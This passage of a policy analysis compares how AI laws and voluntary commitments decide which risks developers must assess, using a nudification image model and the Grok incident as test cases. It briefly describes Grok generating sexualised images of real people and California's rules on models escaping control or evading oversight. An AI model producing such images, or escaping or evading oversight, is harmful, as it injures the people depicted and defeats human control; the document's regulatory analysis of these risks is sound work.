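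Access to models matters most for risks that a provider has left out. An official who has only the Model Report can see what the provider examined, but not what it would have found by examining something else. With access, the AI Office could have its own experts test for an omitted risk. The Office would first have to suspect the risk, which is easier for a known problem such as cyber offence than for a new kind of behaviour.

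The Commission planned its guidelines on general-purpose models to clarify which models the rules cover, which of those pose systemic risk, and who counts as the provider. The answers determine who has to identify risks. To decide which risks to identify, providers depend mainly on the Act's definition of systemic risk and the Code.

The AI Office can influence which risks signatories consider without rewriting the Code. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office and the scientific panel that advises it when they compile their list of risks. If the Office published a warning about a new form of misuse, every signatory would have to consider it in its next assessment, regardless of its acceptable use policy. A signatory could still conclude that the risk was not systemic for its model. Making a fifth risk compulsory would require a formal update to the Code. The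 Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027.

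## How other regulators draw the line

Other lawmakers differ on which dangers a technology company must examine. Colorado limited developers' duties to intended uses. An international set of commitments refers to foreseeable misuse, and the EU's law on online platforms refers to foreseeable effects. California and New York refer to a short list of catastrophes. Nearly all of these texts use the word "foreseeable", but it may describe a risk, a use or an effect.

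The tests are easier to compare using a single case. A company offers a general-purpose image model whose terms forbid sexual images of real people, but users upload photographs of classmates and colleagues and have the model undress them. The company neither wants nor advertises this use, though it could easily have predicted it. Would each rule have required the company to assess this risk before release?

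### Intended uses in Colorado

The closest official precedent for ACT's formula is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, which became law six months before ACT answered the EU survey. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a place to live. Developers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination "arising from the intended and contracted uses".

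The Colorado General Assembly added the limit to intended and contracted uses while debating SB205. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to guard against any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, whatever the use. The limit appears in *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024).

The limit did not apply to deployers, the businesses that use such a system. They had to take reasonable care against all known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Suppose a developer licenses software for ranking job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose whom to dismiss. If the software rated older workers unfairly, the employer's duty of care would have covered the dismissals, but the developer's would not.

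Developers still had to consider other uses, because they had to give deployers a statement of the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses" and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. To write that statement, the developer of the ranking software would have had to think about dismissals, even though its duty of care covered only recruitment. After a substantial modification, a deployer also had to record how far its use had departed from what the developer intended.

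Colorado has little or no experience of enforcing this test. The Act was due to apply from February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit challenged the Act, the attorney general confirmed that the state would not enforce it over the summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor had already signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May.

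Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act drops the duty of care for developers and deployers. It also drops deployers' impact assessments and risk-management programmes, as the privacy organisation EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The remaining duties are mostly to disclose information. The 2024 Act asked developers to describe a system's reasonably foreseeable uses. They must now describe its "intended uses" instead, although they must still mention harmful uses they know about.

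Intended use also limits developers' liability. When a decision breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The list makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability through its contract terms. If its salespeople recommend the ranking software for dismissals, the developer may be liable even though the contract mentions only recruitment. But the list doesn't cover a use that the developer forbids and doesn't want to sell.

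In Colorado, whether the law covers a chatbot can depend on its usage policy. The 2024 Act exempted a chatbot if its policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, but not if the chatbot in practice became a substantial factor in an important decision. The new law exempts a chatbot if its policy prohibits using the output in such decisions and nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for them. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the law for this reason.

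A manager might still ask an exempt chatbot which of two applicants to hire. The exemption arguably then fails, because the text refers to what "a person" intended and does not specify the developer. If the exemption holds, the rejected applicant loses the notice and human review that the law otherwise provides. Ordinary anti-discrimination law would still apply to the employer, but a sentence in a usage policy will help determine whether the notice and review duties exist, which is the incentive that critics of a narrow scope worry about.

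Neither Colorado law covers the image model, because making a picture is not a decision about somebody's job or loan. The test also wouldn't help if legislators copied it into a law on sexual images. The company's terms forbid the harmful use, so the harm doesn't arise from an intended or contracted use.

### Foreseeable use and misuse in the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits them to assess the risks of their most advanced models and systems before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. Assessments should consider the models' capabilities, the context in which the companies develop and deploy them, and how well safeguards reduce "the risks associated with their foreseeable use and misuse".

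The sentence covers misuse as well as use and gives the provider's intentions no special weight. Context matters too, as Khlaaf and others have argued it should, but it is to be considered together with capabilities. The companies also promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for "severe and novel threats", which would be hard to find by looking only at familiar harms.

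The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six months before ACT asked for a narrower scope, many of the companies that would have to carry out the risk assessments had publicly accepted that these should cover foreseeable misuse. This weakens the argument that examining misuse is impractical, though a company may accept an aim voluntarily and still object to a regulator enforcing it.

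Under the commitments, each company was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" and set its own thresholds for when a risk becomes intolerable, with input from governments as appropriate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts four companies that had joined since the summit, but only twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. All the policies METR studied for its first report, in August 2024, used thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

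Making fake nude images of classmates is plainly a foreseeable misuse of the image model. But the company's framework would cover it only if the company decided the harm was severe enough. The company might well decide that it was not, since it could point to other companies whose thresholds concern weapons and cyberattacks. Under the commitments, no regulator could overrule that decision.

### Foreseeable effects under the Digital Services Act

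The EU's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), contains a duty that closely resembles the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to identify systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of their service "or from the use made of their services".

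That last phrase covers any use, whether or not the company planned it. If people use a video site to organise harassment, the harassment is part of the use made of the service. Article 34 also requires companies to consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including dignity, private life and the rights of the child. Here, as in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, "foreseeable" describes the effect. Companies must also assess the risk of spreading illegal content, and the article does not require that risk to be foreseeable.

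The second paragraph of Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires platforms to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation", influences the risks. For example, a network of fake accounts might push a false story into millions of feeds. The paragraph also requires them to consider how material that breaks their own terms might spread, so a company cannot shorten its list of risks by forbidding a use in its terms.

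Article 34 limits the work by requiring an assessment to be specific to the service and proportionate to the risks, considering their severity and probability. A platform could therefore spend little time on a minor risk without leaving it out of the assessment. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

A broad duty can become narrow in practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) examines the first report on systemic risks by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Board covered only risks that had already materialised, although the law also includes foreseeable effects. The paper argues that this weakened the law's purpose of anticipating harm. It also found no clear link between the Board's sources and particular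 claims, which made the evidence hard to check. The Board's report did not change what platforms have to assess, but a company that reads it for guidance might conclude that assessing observed harm is enough.

If the company builds its image model into a very large social network, Article 34 covers the sexual images in several ways. They violate the victims' privacy and dignity, many are illegal, and they result from how people use the service. If the company instead offers the same model through a separate app with 2 million users, Article 34 doesn't apply because the service is too small, even though the images may be just as harmful to the person in the photograph.

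### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

Something similar happened on the social network X in late December 2025, when users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs posted there. Grok published many of the results as public replies, and some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That figure includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the group did not establish how many of the people had consented.

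xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The misuse was nevertheless easy to foresee. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and The Verge had reported in August 2025 that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of a famous singer without a request for nudity. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

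On 26 January, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. It set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the network, including the spread of manipulated sexual images, and whether X had carried out a risk assessment before launching those features. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach. But its questions were about how X had prepared for what users might do, so X could not answer them merely by pointing to a policy that forbids such images.

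Regulators can ban harmful uses of AI as well as require assessments. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, as the European Commission announced that month. Lawmakers added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July.

General image models make a ban on nudification tools difficult to design. A ban based only on an app's stated purpose would catch a product called "Undress Anyone" but miss a general model that does the same thing on request. Extending the ban to every system capable of making such images would catch nearly all powerful image models, including those whose providers work hard to prevent them. A workable rule for general models therefore has to depend on how predictable the images are and what safeguards the provider has in place.

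### Catastrophic outcomes in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, begins with the worst outcomes. It applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on such a model, or its use or deployment, will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

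- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not mention intended use. Someone who seeks help with a biological weapon is misusing the model under any normal policy, so the first kind of conduct is mostly misuse. The legislature's findings also refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

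California's definition, however, covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal group used a model to write its attack software but directed the attack itself, the harm might fall outside the definition even if it cost billions. The extortion operation in Anthropic's misuse report, which AI agents carried out almost alone, would come closer to meeting this condition, but it would also have to cause enough damage.

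The size threshold applies to each incident separately. One attack that killed 60 people would meet it, but ten unrelated attacks that each killed 40 would not, although they would kill 400 people in total. A developer may study smaller harms, but the statute doesn't require it.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. This is a version of SIIA's marginal-risk test, but it doesn't let a developer dismiss its model's advice on weapons merely because a rival's model already gives the same advice. That improvement helps keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

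Under SB 53, developers must publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments. Publishing the intended uses therefore informs the public about the model but doesn't limit what the developer assesses. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that described its model misleadingly to make it look safer could break the law.

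The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers report on these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California's rule therefore covers a model that misbehaves before it has any customers, which an intended-use test covers poorly.

The statute does not define "foreseeable", and a large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company could take a narrow view of what it can foresee. Incident reporting is a partial check. A developer must normally tell the Office within 15 days if it discovers that a loss of control over a frontier model has caused death or bodily injury. That duty applies even to a single injury, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

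The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a frontier developer's work on a model or its use or deployment. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York exempts universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California does neither expressly.

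Neither law would require the company to examine sexual images. Its model may be below the computation threshold, and even a large number of such images would not involve any of the listed kinds of conduct. The reason differs from Colorado's. California would exclude the harm because it is not on the state's short list, whether or not the company's terms forbid the images.

### Guidance on misuse and proposals in Congress

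The U.S. AI Safety Institute has also drafted guidance that is almost the reverse of ACT's proposal. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) covers the risk that people will deliberately misuse a powerful general model to harm public safety or national security, but not the risk of accidental harm. The first of its seven objectives is identifying potential misuse. The others are planning, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, reducing it, monitoring misuse and disclosing what the developer has done.

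The Institute acknowledged most of the practical problems that supporters of a narrow scope raise, including the number of possible uses. It added that testers may be unable to replicate a criminal's resources, and that some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. A model that looks dangerous on a simple test may prove less dangerous under realistic conditions, as later happened with novices in the laboratory. The Institute concluded that developers should collaborate and gather better evidence, and did not suggest leaving misuse out until the methods improve.

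The Institute also explained why much of the work should fall to the original developer, which knows the most about the model's design and basic abilities and can act early enough to reduce risks in many later products. Cloud companies, app stores and the firms that build on the model have responsibilities too. The Institute divided responsibility between model and system, as Microsoft wanted, but did not limit the developer to a list of intended uses.

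Of the texts compared here, only this one names the harm in the image case. Its examples of misuse include child sexual abuse material and "non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real individuals". It applies only to the risk the model adds, so the company would compare its model with existing photo-editing software. A tool that lets an unskilled user undress someone in a photo in seconds would probably add a great deal of risk.

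The guidance is voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a second draft for public comment. It relied partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked later that month. It is useful here mainly as evidence that technical officials thought a developer could look for misuse systematically. NIST, the standards agency that housed the Institute, said the revision incorporated comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

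Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If a regulator decides whether a model may be released, a developer gains less by leaving a danger off its own list, because the regulator may look for it anyway.

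The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to the dispute about intention. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to look for those risks beforehand. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the rules in California and New York could remain in force.

### Why a discrimination law and a catastrophe law may differ

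Colorado had a better reason for an intended-use limit than ACT did. An employer that uses ranking software in an unexpected way is an identifiable business that knows how it is using the software and can answer for the result. The 2024 Act applied the limit to the developer's duty of care but not to the employer's, so some responsibility passed from the developer to the employer. No comparable business takes on responsibility when a terrorist asks a model for help, or when a teenager at home uses one to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude.

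The harms also differ in how far the law can repair them. A job applicant who suffers discrimination can sue for compensation, and a court may order the employer to change its practice, though many victims never find out why they were rejected. The harm from intimate images can be only partly repaired, because a victim may never get every copy removed. Nobody can adequately compensate the victims of a severe epidemic. It makes sense to require more investigation in advance where harm is hardest to repair.

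Lawmakers can therefore have good reasons to leave something out. NIST AI 800-1 does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on civil rights, appreciated that the second draft was more explicit about this limited scope. A guide to managing deliberate misuse can leave out accidental bias as long as other rules deal with it. A list of systemic risks is meant to cover more, so a provider can't justify leaving out misuse by citing a discrimination law with a narrower aim.

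These laws also address ACT's concern about small companies. California exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold for the number of users. These thresholds reduce the number of companies that have the heaviest duties without reducing what the largest ones must do.

California and New York require far less than a complete search for misuse, so supporters of a narrow scope can fairly argue that a law can take misuse seriously while covering only a few outcomes. But those legislatures chose and published the outcomes themselves, whereas under ACT's formula each provider would influence its own list through its description of the model.

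The image model shows that separate laws with separate aims can leave a harm uncovered. No single incident is harmful enough for a catastrophe law, the harm involves no decision that a discrimination law would regulate, and the model may reach users through an app too small for the Digital Services Act. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering it, because signatories must draw upon non-consensual intimate images as an example when they compile their list of risks, but a provider may still conclude that the risk is not systemic. The table compares the other instruments that set out which risks or uses a developer is responsible for.

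| Instrument | Test | Does misuse count? | Result for the image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Foreseeable discrimination from "intended and contracted uses" | Not under the developer's duty of care | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Uses the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for, among others | Not for the developer's liability, but it must disclose known harmful uses | Not covered |
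| Seoul commitments | "Foreseeable use and misuse", with a focus on severe risks | Yes | Covered if the company considers the harm severe |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Risks from a service's design, functioning or use, including foreseeable effects | Yes | Covered on a very large platform, but not in a small app |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | Yes, if it could lead to a listed catastrophe | Not covered |
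| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security | Yes, and accidents do not | Covered, but the guidance is voluntary |
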